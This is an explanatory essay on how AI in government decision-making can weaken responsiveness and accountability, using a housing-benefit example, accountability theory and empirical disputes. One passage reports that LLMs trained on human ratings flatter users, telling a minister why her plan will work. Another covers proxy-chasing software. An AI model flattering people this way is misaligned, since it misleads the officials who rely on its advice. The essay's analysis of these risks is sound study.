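# How government can lose touch with the people it serves when AI shapes its decisions, and who answers for the result

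## What ties a government to the people it serves

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit applications, look for fraud, summarise what citizens write to them and draft letters, reports and rules. Some scholars and officials fear that this weakens the tie between a government and its population. They worry that decisions will follow the software's data and targets, that officials will trust its results too much, and that people harmed by a decision will find nobody who has to answer for it. Others expect the reverse. In *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists productivity, responsiveness and accountability as gains for governments that use AI, whereas the critics expect governments to lose the last two.

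In the OECD's most recent count, its index for 2023, 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal processes, while 33% had used it to improve the design and delivery of policy. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and they don't measure whether using AI helped.

### One housing benefit, from need to correction

A country might pay tenants on low incomes up to €600 a month towards their rent. If rents rise until the cheapest family flat in the capital costs €800, families cover the gap out of their food budgets. Ministry officials learn of that need only through signals, which several groups of people have to handle before any family gets more money.

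| Stage | What happens | Where AI can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Rent outgrows the benefit | Nowhere: the family is short of money whether or not any system records it |
| Signal | Tenants vote, complain, answer surveys and reply to consultations | Tenants or lobbyists generate replies; the ministry asks a model to answer in the tenants' place |
| Analysis | Analysts estimate how many families fall short, and by how much | A model summarises 20,000 replies or forecasts rents |
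| Draft | A civil servant writes a new formula and the reasons for it | A model writes either or both |
| Decision | The minister signs, parliament votes, and caseworkers then rule on each claim | A model briefs the minister; software scores or settles claims |
| Effect | The right money arrives, or it does not | Software calculates, pays and stops payments |
| Complaint | Families appeal | A chatbot takes the appeal; a tenant uses one to write it |
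| Correction | The ministry repays a family or repairs the formula | A model searches the appeals for a common error |

In *The Quality of Democracy*, Powell (2004) described the earlier part of such a chain, from citizens' preferences through elections to policymaking, and pointed out that it can fail at every link. His examples include control over information, campaign promises that winners drop, rule by decree and corruption, all of which can happen without computers.

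One of the two kinds of AI system that matter most here is the large language model (LLM), which developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. It answers a request by producing a likely continuation piece by piece. Its text usually reads well whether or not the content is true.

A risk-scoring model uses records of past cases, such as benefit claims that officials later found to be right or wrong, to find features associated with the wrong ones. It then gives each new claim a score, such as a 12% chance of overpayment. The score describes how similar claims turned out and doesn't prove anything about the family making the new claim.

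People can notice and contest an AI's influence on their own case more easily than its influence on general policy. When a risk score leads an office to stop a family's payment, the family notices and has a decision to appeal. When an LLM summary leaves out the replies of rural tenants, the formula changes for everyone, and no tenant receives a letter about it. The two kinds of influence overlap in practice, because an office that applies one badly chosen threshold to ten thousand claims has made policy without a minister's approval.

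### Responsiveness, authenticity and decoupling

Responsiveness is the degree to which public decisions change because citizens' needs or wishes change. *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, a contribution to a 2026 journal forum on the subject, stresses that preferences must cause outcomes, not just match them. If a minister raises the housing benefit because landlords asked for it, the government has not responded to tenants, even though they wanted the increase.

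Political scientists usually measure responsiveness with a straight line, which Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, writes as

Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

Here β is responsiveness, meaning how much more likely a policy becomes as public support for it grows. The constant α is the level of policy at zero support, and e stands for every other influence. The formula covers people's wishes rather than their needs, because surveys can measure wishes more easily. A family too busy or too frightened to answer a survey may have the greatest need.

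Authenticity requires that the views a government acts on come from real citizens, and that the reasons it gives for a decision be the ones its officials actually had. A lobby group violates the first requirement if it generates five thousand letters from imaginary tenants. A ministry violates the second if it chooses a policy to save money and then has an LLM write a justification about fairness to taxpayers.

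Decoupling is a weakening of the link between what a population needs or wants and what its government decides, including people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. A housing ministry that starts with a poor formula stays tied to its tenants if it reads their complaints and fixes the formula within the year. Without a working complaints procedure, even a ministry with a good formula will lose touch the next time rents change.

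### Accountability, step by step

Accountability concerns what happens after a decision. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, thought writers had stretched the word until it meant little more than good government. He therefore defined it narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

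Suppose the benefit office cuts a family's payment from €600 to €350 because software has matched the claim to undeclared income. The office is the actor, and the tribunal that hears the family's appeal is the forum. The office must first give the tribunal an account that justifies the cut. "The system flagged the claim" is not enough, because it only reports what happened. The tribunal then asks questions, such as whether the income belonged to this claimant or to somebody with the same name, and how often such matches prove wrong. If the office cannot answer because its supplier keeps the software's workings secret, the procedure breaks down at this step, even if the paperwork is complete. Finally, the tribunal gives its judgment, which may be followed by an order to repay the family, a fine, or discipline for an official.

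Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition of accountability. Bovens kept them in, arguing that their mere possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. Consequences can be informal, and another body may impose them. For example, an ombudsman who cannot order a repayment can publish a finding, and parliament can then press the minister.

This narrow meaning excludes transparency and participation, which often pass for accountability. Publishing the rules of the matching software is transparency, which Bovens counts only as a precondition for accountability because no particular body has to examine what the ministry published. Consulting tenants about the formula is participation, which comes before the decision and involves neither judgment nor consequences. A ministry that raises the benefit promptly but refuses to explain any rejection is therefore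 responsive but unaccountable.

Public bodies answer to several forums. Bovens lists political ones (voters, parliament, the media), courts, administrative bodies such as auditors and ombudsmen, professional peers, and social groups. He doubts that social groups usually have the power to judge and sanction. Each forum looks for something different, so a court will ask whether the housing formula is lawful, an auditor whether the money was well spent, and a tenants' union whether people kept their homes.

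Forums also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that an outsider can hardly work out who did what. A forum can hold the whole organisation liable, make the person at the top answer for everybody, blame every member alike, or judge each official by their own contribution. Bovens finds the last approach the fairest, but it is also the most demanding because the forum has to reconstruct each contribution. In the housing case, the contributors now include the supplier's engineers, whoever chose the training records and whoever set the threshold.

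### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim to test is that AI's influence on government decisions makes those decisions follow people's needs less closely, makes officials surer of them than the evidence justifies, and makes it harder for people to get an explanation, a judgment and a remedy.

Errors by AI do not show that it weakens the tie between a government and the people it serves, since human officials err too. For the claim to hold, AI's errors must be more frequent or more harmful than the ones they replace, or harder to notice and repair. The claim would be weaker if LLM summaries of consultation replies picked up comments from rural tenants that tired readers used to miss. It would also be weaker if caseworkers with a risk score overruled it when it was wrong and made fewer mistakes than colleagues without one, or if a system's logs let a tribunal reconstruct in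 an hour a decision that once rested on an official's memory. The OECD expects gains of this general kind, including better oversight through real-time monitoring. The claim might also hold for one stage of the process but not another.

### Whom policy follows already

Any effect of AI has to be compared with government as it is now, and political scientists disagree about how closely policy follows what citizens want. The best-known dispute is about the United States. Martin Gilens collected surveys on 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. He estimated support for each change among Americans at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether it took place within four years. In 2014, he and Benjamin Page concluded from these data that economic elites and business groups have strong influence on policy, while average citizens have little or no independent influence.

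Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, and their support across the proposals correlates at 0.94. Average citizens may therefore often get the policies they want even if nobody listens to them, which Gilens and Page called democracy by coincidence. Enns replied in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even where the two groups differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns reports Gilens's objection that there is not enough coincidence for middle-income Americans to be satisfied with what they get.

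Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, challenged the statistical model behind the causal conclusion. Gilens replied in *Simulating representation* that 2,000 random resamplings of the data reproduced the original margins of error almost exactly. He argued that these margins were small enough to distinguish a tiny influence from a large one. Resampling is a good check on precision, but it cannot show that the model was the right one.

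In 2026 Enns raised a more damaging objection. To separate the groups, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns showed that this selection produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in each part of the data fades or reverses in the data as a whole.

As an invented example, suppose ten more points of support among the poor always raise a proposal's chance of adoption by three points. The proposals that the affluent like better average 40% support among the poor and have a 32% chance. The proposals that the poor like better average 60% support among the poor, which would give them a 38% chance, but some other factor lowers it by six points, also to 32%. An analyst who fits a single line to both sets will find a slope much smaller than three points for every ten, and wrongly conclude that support among the poor has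 little effect on adoption.

Enns did not claim that poor people's opinions influence policy. When he applied his corrected method to a simulated world in which policy followed only the affluent, he still found an apparent effect of poor people's opinions, because the groups' preferences overlap so much. Nobody can tell from these data which income group policy follows. The result for the public as a whole is firmer. With every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, public opinion had a coefficient of 3.11, compared with 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups (a higher number means a stronger association with policy adoption). The difference between public opinion and business groups could be due to chance, and Enns concedes that he cannot know whether this is the true model.

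Ending a tax penalty on married couples and helping students who could not afford college each had 81% support among the affluent. Among the poor, 52% supported the first and 94% the second, yet the first belongs to the class of proposals more likely to be adopted. Enns doubts that this pattern amounts to an advantage for the affluent, because it also favours measures that most of them oppose. One example is a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, which 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this was close to what most people took Gilens to mean. Enns answered that many readers took the claim of no influence literally. The two men agree that the surveys do not reach the truly rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income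 of about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, can earn between them.

The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence has lost its main support, but equal influence remains unproven. Housing benefit goes to poor tenants, for whom the evidence is weakest. The data also cover only whether a policy was adopted, and a law can still fail in the benefit office. The evidence therefore doesn't support critics of AI who assume that poor tenants have a healthy tie to government, or advocates who assume that these tenants have nothing to lose.

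### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show how a government might lose touch with the people it serves and which assumptions that requires, such as that caseworkers lack time to check an AI system's score, but not how often those assumptions hold.

Experiments are the best source of evidence on cause and effect. If a researcher gives risk scores to a randomly chosen half of a group of caseworkers, any difference between the two halves' decisions can be attributed to the scores. But the case files in these experiments are often made up, and no family loses its home over a wrong decision. Studies of systems in use involve real families and deadlines, but they usually lack a comparison group. If errors rise after a ministry buys software, the cause may be staff cuts made the same year.

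Case reports on disasters such as Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, give the most detailed accounts of how a failure passed from one stage to the next. Investigators write these reports because something went badly wrong, so readers can't tell from them how common such failures are.

Surveys record what people think of AI in government, which matters for consent, but they don't show whether a system's decisions are correct. A tenant may trust a system that underpays her. Compliance records, such as the lists of AI uses that US agencies publish, show whether officials completed the required paperwork. Somebody still has to check, case by case, whether a tribunal could use that paperwork to question the benefit office.

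## Theory: how AI between officials and the facts can mislead them

A minister who signs a new housing formula has the right to decide it, but her staff may have more influence on it than she does. She has read a three-page brief, and they have read the tenants' replies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she does so only if she has learned enough to know which option she prefers. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice of her own could be worse. Her expected benefit is

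E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

Here B is what her favourite option is worth to her, E is the chance that she learns about the options herself, g(E) is the effort this takes, and e is the chance that the subordinate learns about them. α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of B she still gets, on average, when the subordinate's favourite goes through. A minister with too many files masters only a few of them, so E is small and what she gets depends almost entirely on α. If her staff want roughly what she wants, rubber-stamping does little harm.

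*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies a similar split to AI. It starts from imperial China, where emperors made the final decisions while ministers and secretaries controlled what reached them. Niu argues that software that finds documents, drafts answers and supplies performance figures can gain similar control without anyone intending it.

### Selection: which documents an official sees

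After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors used eunuchs of the inner court as messengers to get orders to their commanders faster than the civil service could. Over time, the eunuchs gained the power to send some reports up first and hold others back. This let them influence the emperor's decisions without forging anything. If news of a famine arrived after he had approved a military campaign, it could no longer affect that decision.

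Niu's modern counterpart is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes a few of them to an LLM, which then answers from those few. An embedding model first turns every text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then compares the list for the official's question, q, with the list for each document, d:

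similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The software ranks the documents by this number and passes the top k to the LLM. If a housing ministry asks why tenants fall short on rent and k is 50, the LLM answers from 50 of the 20,000 replies. The official gets a fluent summary with sources that gives no hint of what the other 19,950 people wrote.

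Niu fears that such software puts minority views out of reach, because the embedding model learned to judge similarity from texts that contain few such views. The paper does not measure this. In a narrower test, reported in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents for each of 250 factual questions. The documents in each pair differed in one respect, and the team checked which one the retrieval software scored higher. It gave higher scores to documents that were short, put the key sentence first, repeated the name in the question, or spelled that name exactly as the question did. The team then paired a document that had several of these features but no answer with one that contained the answer. Even the best retrieval models scored the document with the answer higher in fewer than 10% of cases. LLMs given the misleading documents performed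 34% worse than LLMs given no documents.

A tenant might write two pages about her mother's illness and mention near the end that she uses food money to make up the rent. A landlords' association might send one paragraph that uses the words "housing benefit shortfall" three times. Software with these biases would rank the association first, even though nobody in the ministry had decided that landlords matter more. But Fayyaz and colleagues designed their decoys to make the software fail, and some of the models they tested date from 2021. The 10% figure is a worst case and a poor guide to how often a real consultation would go wrong.

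A ministry can skip the ranking by having a model read every reply, in batches. The model then selects what to keep when it summarises them, since a three-page summary can't hold 20,000 replies.

### Drafting: the proposal that becomes the decision

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chief minister to rule alone. This left emperors with more paperwork than one man could handle. Secretaries began to read each petition and attach a slip with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write his own reply. Approving took one stroke of the brush, while refusing meant going back to the file and working out a new answer. According to the official history that Niu quotes, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

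An LLM's draft creates the same imbalance, and its smooth prose gives readers no sign that they should look closer, whereas a tired junior's clumsy draft would warn them. Niu's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. Niu blames the lawyer less than his situation, because looking up every citation took far more effort than signing. The made-up precedents still came to light, and the lawyer was penalized. In litigation, an opponent has good reason to look up the cases, but there may be no one with a similar reason to check a draft housing rule.

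AI drafting also threatens the authenticity of the government's stated reasons, because a model that writes the formula usually writes the reasons for it too. If the minister signs them unchanged, parliament will later question her about reasons that no official held when she decided.

Signing the software's drafts by default improves policy when they are better than what the official would have written. The damage depends on how often the drafts are wrong and whether anybody checks them.

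### When checking stops being worth the effort

Niu's argument rests on what the paper calls a verification gap, the difference between what an official signs and what that official can afford to check. An illustrative calculation shows how the gap can open without any laziness or blind faith in machines. An official who thinks only of her own costs will check a draft if

error rate × personal loss × chance of catching the error > cost of checking

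Suppose a missed error does an official 1,000 units of harm through reprimands and lost promotion, checking catches 80% of errors, and checking takes time she values at 40 units. At an error rate of 5%, the harm she expects to avoid by checking equals the value of her time.

| Error rate of the drafts | Expected gain from checking one draft | Does she check? | Errors per 1,000 drafts | Errors that get through |
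|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | Yes | 100 | 20 |
| 6% | 48 | Yes | 60 | 12 |
| 4% | 32 | No | 40 | 40 |
| 2% | 16 | No | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 8 | No | 10 | 10 |

When a supplier cuts its product's error rate from 10% to 2%, 20 families still get a wrong decision. Cutting the rate from 6% to 4% more than triples the number of wrong decisions. At 1%, families are better off than they ever were with a diligent official, so the problem fades if accuracy keeps improving.

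The official's calculation leaves out the harm to the family. If a wrongly stopped payment costs the family 5,000, checking at a 2% error rate would cost 40 and prevent 80 in expected losses, but the official who has to do the checking gains only 16. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict between a worker's interests and the institution's more fully. Workers in the model choose how much to delegate to AI and how hard to check its work. Their payoff changes linearly with the share of work they delegate, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny change in skill can switch a worker from one to the other. People who are good at spotting errors become more valuable to the institution, while weaker checkers may delegate too much and do worse than before they had AI. The model produces this result without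 assuming that anyone misjudges the software.

An employer could try paying people to stay alert. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed rises sharply as the AI gets more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An organisation may even have reason to prefer a worse system that keeps its staff alert. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a general version of the result about pay in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment that sustains a given effort must be at least C/p, where p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant, so a fall in p from 10% to 2% multiplies that minimum by five. More sophisticated bonus schemes slow this growth, but if they reward only accuracy, the payment still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

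Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for finding them. In the example above, an office could mix 40 faulty files into 1,000 genuine ones with a 2% error rate, and treat missing a planted error as seriously as missing a real one. The official would face 60 errors in 1,040 files. Checking a file would be worth about 46 to her, more than the 40 it costs, and only 4 of the 20 genuine errors would get through. The scheme works only if staff can't recognise the planted files and the office removes any they miss before those files reach a family.

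Real checkers may do worse than the calculation assumes. Human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare faults, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out, so the 80% catch rate could fall as better drafts make faults rarer. The evidence on effort is mixed. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, but also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The paper recommends letting software decide the cases it is confident about and leaving the uncertain ones to people. That would save a great deal of pointless checking, as long as the software's confidence is reliable.

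A second AI could check the first. If this cut the cost of checking from 40 to 10, checking would be worthwhile even at a 2% error rate. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that a checker which shares the first system's weaknesses will miss the same errors. If the checker caught 20% of errors instead of 80%, 16 of the 20 errors would go out, and the ministry could still report that it had checked every draft.

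### Proxies: getting what the office measures

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. Suppose a jobcentre must send 1,000 jobseekers to one of two programmes. Programme A closes 80% of cases, and 40% of those people get lasting work, which makes 320. Programme B closes 50% of cases, and 80% of those people get lasting work, which makes 400. Software set to maximise closed cases will choose A, because it closes 800 cases and B closes 500, and 80 fewer people will end up in lasting work. A would be the right choice if more than half of its closed cases led to lasting work, but the office can't tell whether they do from a count of closed cases.

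Human managers chase targets too, but a caseworker may remember that her last three clients from programme A were back within two months, and quietly send the next one to B. Software lacks that information unless somebody records who comes back, and it applies its target to all 1,000 people. Niu cites the real case of a widely used health-risk algorithm that treated the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need. It gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and the flaw went largely unnoticed until outside researchers examined the algorithm.

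MacQuillan argues in *Public policymaking*, an essay for the British anti-poverty charity JRF, that such failures are inherent in AI. In his view, it replaces policymaking with a distorted form of technical action and devalues what people know about their own situation. The jobseekers in programme A would indeed know within weeks that the jobs don't last. But the example does not support his wider conclusion, because the same software would choose B if the office changed the target to "in work after six months". The difficulty is that the office would have to wait half a year and then pay somebody to find out who was still in work.

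*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline (2026)* studies the expense of checking in an economic model of firms whose AI agents pursue a proxy score. More checking makes the agents put less of their capacity into the score. In this model, extra checking leaves society better off when firms pay for it by buying a little less AI, but not in every case. A jobcentre could do the equivalent by spending part of its software budget on phoning former clients, although it doesn't compete for workers as the firms in the model do.

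Developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers, which are only a proxy for the quality of those answers. If raters prefer confident and agreeable answers, training rewards those qualities along with accuracy. Niu compares this with a story from the Qin court, in which the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. The comparison is loose, since the officials who called it a horse lied out of fear and a model has nothing to fear. But researchers have measured flattery in LLMs, and a minister who asks one why her plan will work may get a list of reasons why it will.

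### A test on ten democracies

Niu also looked for statistical evidence of the problem. If digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears of them, countries with more of it should have fewer AI failures on record. Niu recorded whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, contained any incident from each of ten advanced industrial democracies in each year from 2016 to 2024. Niu measured digital administration using the previous year's United Nations Online Service Index, which rates how far a government has moved its services online.

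| Outcome | Estimate for online services | Standard error | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident on record, linear model | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 country-years, 10 countries |
| Any incident on record, logit model | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 country-years, 6 countries |
| Incidents per million inhabitants (log) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 country-years, 10 countries |

The index runs from 0 to 1. In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that a year has any incident on record. In the logit model, the same rise goes with a fall of almost half in the odds. The linear estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The logit estimate is, but only with the four countries that had an incident in every year or in none left out. Both models compare each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between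 countries, such as language. The UN publishes its index only every second year, so the 80 rows contain less information than 80 independent observations would.

Even a precise estimate would leave the main question open, because

incidents on record = failures × share of failures that become public

A country with 100 failures of which 5% become public has the same number of incidents on record as a country with 10 failures of which half become public. Niu concedes this, and writes that the data cannot rule out that highly digital states are simply safer. Niu nevertheless leans towards hidden failures, because online services made no clear difference to the number of incidents once one had come to light. That inference is weak, since the estimate of −0.018 has a standard error of 0.124 and is compatible with an effect in either direction. Niu also describes the model behind this estimate,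 the third in the paper, as covering only cases where an incident was on record, yet it uses the same 80 country-years as the first model, which must include years without any.

The database is poorly suited to this purpose. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists five steps between a harm and an entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and fall within its scope. If half of the cases passed each step, 1,000 harms would produce about 31 entries. If 60% did, they would produce about 78. A small difference in press freedom or public curiosity can therefore change the number of entries enough to look like a large difference in safety.

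Attention also changes over time, so comparing a country with its own past does not correct for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI raises the number of reports, while journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. It suggests that growing underreporting is much the stronger effect. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses 962 incidents from the database and warns that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that such databases give too much space to large, English-speaking actors, including AI companies.

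The most serious problem for Niu's purpose is that the database is largely about companies. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 657 incidents in May 2024, with Tesla, Facebook and Google as the most frequent deployers. Four named people had submitted about half of all entries. The database also had no field for the country, so a researcher has to assign one to each incident. A car crash can therefore be counted as evidence about a government's administration.

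A better test would have auditors draw 1,000 benefit decisions at random in each country, work them out again by hand, and compare the errors they find with those that had already reached a newspaper or a court. That would measure how often decisions are wrong separately from how often the errors become public.

### Human advisers filter too, and nobody can rerun them

Every intermediary in Niu's histories was human, including the eunuchs who held back reports and the courtiers who called a deer a horse. Aghion and Tirole's explanation of why an overloaded superior signs what others put before her doesn't depend on AI either. Human advisers have careers to protect and favourite projects to promote, so a system that a ministry has set up for its own purposes could have a higher α than the advisers it would replace. An official can also ask an LLM for the best case against her own plan without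 putting anybody's job at risk, though she has to think of asking.

AI changes how errors spread. If twelve analysts each overlook some of the replies, they will probably overlook different ones, and a colleague may notice. A single model used by every department can miss the same kind of reply in all of them. But once engineers find the fault, they can fix it for every department at once, which is faster than correcting twelve analysts.

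A ministry can also record what its software did. If it stores the question, the documents, their ranking and the model version, a reviewer can rerun the task with the rural tenants' replies moved to the top and see whether the summary changes. A reviewer cannot repeat the test with a human adviser, who remembers the first reading and may not know why one letter stuck in his mind. The broader argument that AI could make government easier to oversee depends on such records.

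Niu accepts much of this and proposes that for important decisions the software attach an "evidence bundle". The bundle would list the documents the model received, those it found but ranked too low, and the passages it cut for length, with a short code giving the reason for each exclusion. A reviewer needs to read only a sample of the excluded documents, because there would be far too many for an official who has no time to check even one draft. If one in twenty of the excluded replies describes evictions that the summary leaves out, 60 replies drawn at random will include at least one of them 95% of the time.

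The method has practical limits. Suppliers withdraw old versions of their models. An LLM can also answer the same request differently each time, so a reviewer may need many runs to tell a real effect from chance. A record of the software contains nothing about the person who signed, so unless the ministry also logs what officials open, the file will be the same whether the official read every source or clicked "approve" after four seconds.

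## Theory: whether a state that needs its citizens less will serve them less

Suppose the housing ministry's software works perfectly, and the minister gets an accurate summary of all 20,000 replies and knows that families are paying rent with money they need for food. She may still leave the benefit at €600. Better information helps tenants only if somebody in government has a reason to act on it, and some researchers expect AI to remove such reasons.

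*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Companies and governments would gradually hand more work to AI because each step looked sensible. In the worst case the process ends in human extinction, but the argument about the state doesn't depend on that outcome.

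### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Governments need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and a population that obeys most laws without constant force. Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains much of what states do for people, including public schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security services, and they can refuse an order.

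An invented calculation shows how the need could work in a tenant's favour. Raising the housing benefit by €200 a month costs €2,400 a year for each family. A government that thought only of its own interests would pay if

extra taxes and work + political cost of refusing > cost of the benefit

Suppose the increase lets a nurse stay in the capital, where her work is worth €1,800 a year to the state, and avoiding the lost votes and trouble that a refusal would cause is worth €900 to the government. Together these are worth €2,700, more than the €2,400 increase, so she gets it. If the hospital replaces her with software, only the €900 remains, and the government no longer has a selfish reason to pay her the increase.

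Being needed does not guarantee decent treatment. States that depended on the labour of slaves or serfs took it by force. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done abhorrent things while they still depended on people, and claim only that this dependence set limits. That is plausible, but it suggests that need protects people mainly when they can withhold what the state wants from them.

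The next premise is that AI could give the state what people give it now. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons could replace police officers and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Software could draft laws, apply them and perhaps judge cases. This is a forecast, and the argument holds only if AI takes over most work, because a state that still needs even half its nurses has a reason to make sure they have housing.

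Governments would have strong motives to replace staff with software, which costs less and doesn't build up a power base of its own. A country that refused to automate its army or administration might also fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that a few well-intentioned governments could stop the process.

Elections might continue but matter less. Politicians would still campaign and sign laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Voters would find it harder to understand what such a government was doing. If the government could also predict protests and break them up early, it would risk less by ignoring voters.

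That last worry is partly about filtered information and partly about incentives, which need different remedies. A list of the replies that software left out might correct a minister's picture of the rental market without giving her any reason to care about tenants. Conversely, a government that badly needs its nurses can still underestimate their rents because it relied on a poor summary.

### What happened in countries that live on oil

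Kulveit and colleagues support the claim about incentives with a comparison to rentier states, which get more of their income from a resource such as oil than from taxes. The usual theory is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of important groups, so he has less need to give anyone a say.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo challenged the evidence for this theory. Earlier studies had mostly compared different countries over a few decades. But oil producers may differ from other countries in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil, and a badly run dictatorship may depend on oil because other industries won't invest there. Haber and Menaldo collected data back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. They found no general tendency for oil and other resources to hold back democracy. They also examined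 53 resource-reliant countries individually and found only eight where the resource might have done political harm.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with the same data and kind of model, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They also made a simpler comparison of how often dictatorships became democracies. They counted a country as an oil producer if its output was worth at least $100 per inhabitant a year, in 2007 prices.

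| Period | How often countries with little or no oil became democratic, compared with oil producers |
|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | No statistically significant difference |
| 1940–1980 | Almost exactly the same rate |
| After 1980 | More than twice the rate |

With the threshold at $500, countries below it were five times as likely as producers to become democratic after 1980. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies took most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, mostly in the 1970s, and the profits went to the rulers. Data from 1800 onwards therefore mix about 175 years in which few governments had much oil money with about 30 years in which many did.

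Andersen and Ross also found a clear mistake in Haber and Menaldo's study of the 53 countries. Most of these countries had become more democratic, and Haber and Menaldo took this as a sign that resources did no harm. But countries without oil had moved further towards democracy over the same years.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument in this dispute. Their result holds whichever year from 1982 to 1990 they choose for the break, but it relies heavily on a period when communist rule collapsed across eastern Europe, for reasons that had little to do with who owned oil fields. Their model adjusts for events that affected all countries alike in a given year, but not for events concentrated in one region.

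The larger problem for the comparison with AI is that this research concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that working democracies will decay. Oil money that helps rulers stay in power might equally help an elected government keep its voters content.

Oil states also vary in how they treat people. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a conference paper in favour of taxing AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia, which pays for its citizens' health care and employs many of them. But Saudis can't vote their rulers out. If AI income worked like Saudi oil income, a tenant might get her €800 and still have no way to object when the ministry cut it.

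### Whether paying tax makes people demand more

The theory of rentier states also implies that citizens who pay for a government will watch it more closely than citizens who don't, a prediction researchers can test directly.

For *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) ran experiments with 1,863 people in Indonesia as part of a public awareness campaign. She varied whether they thought about public money as taxes or as a windfall, and what they learned about how the government spent it. Her main finding, according to the Center for Global Development's announcement of her talk *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, was that people were more motivated to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes. But the difference disappeared among people who had information about spending, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a teaching site. If that summary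 is right, citizens could still be motivated to monitor and punish a government funded by AI revenue, provided they could see how it spent the money.

A larger experiment took place in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where almost nobody had paid formal taxes before. The provincial government sent property tax collectors to some of 356 neighbourhoods, chosen at random, and the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Weigel, who ran the study, explains in a post for the World Bank that he measured participation by attendance at public meetings the government held about taxes and spending, and by anonymous evaluations of its work, which residents could leave in a box he set up in the city centre. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods were nearly 5 percentage points more likely to attend a meeting or hand in an evaluation, an increase of roughly 30%. Taking part cost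 the average person about a day's household income.

Most people in the taxed neighbourhoods never paid, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from paying and how much from being registered by the government and visited by a collector. The research centre ICTD points out that a city's first tax changes people's relationship with the state in a way that a later increase may not. Three quarters of those who came to the meetings were men, so the extra voice went mostly to men.

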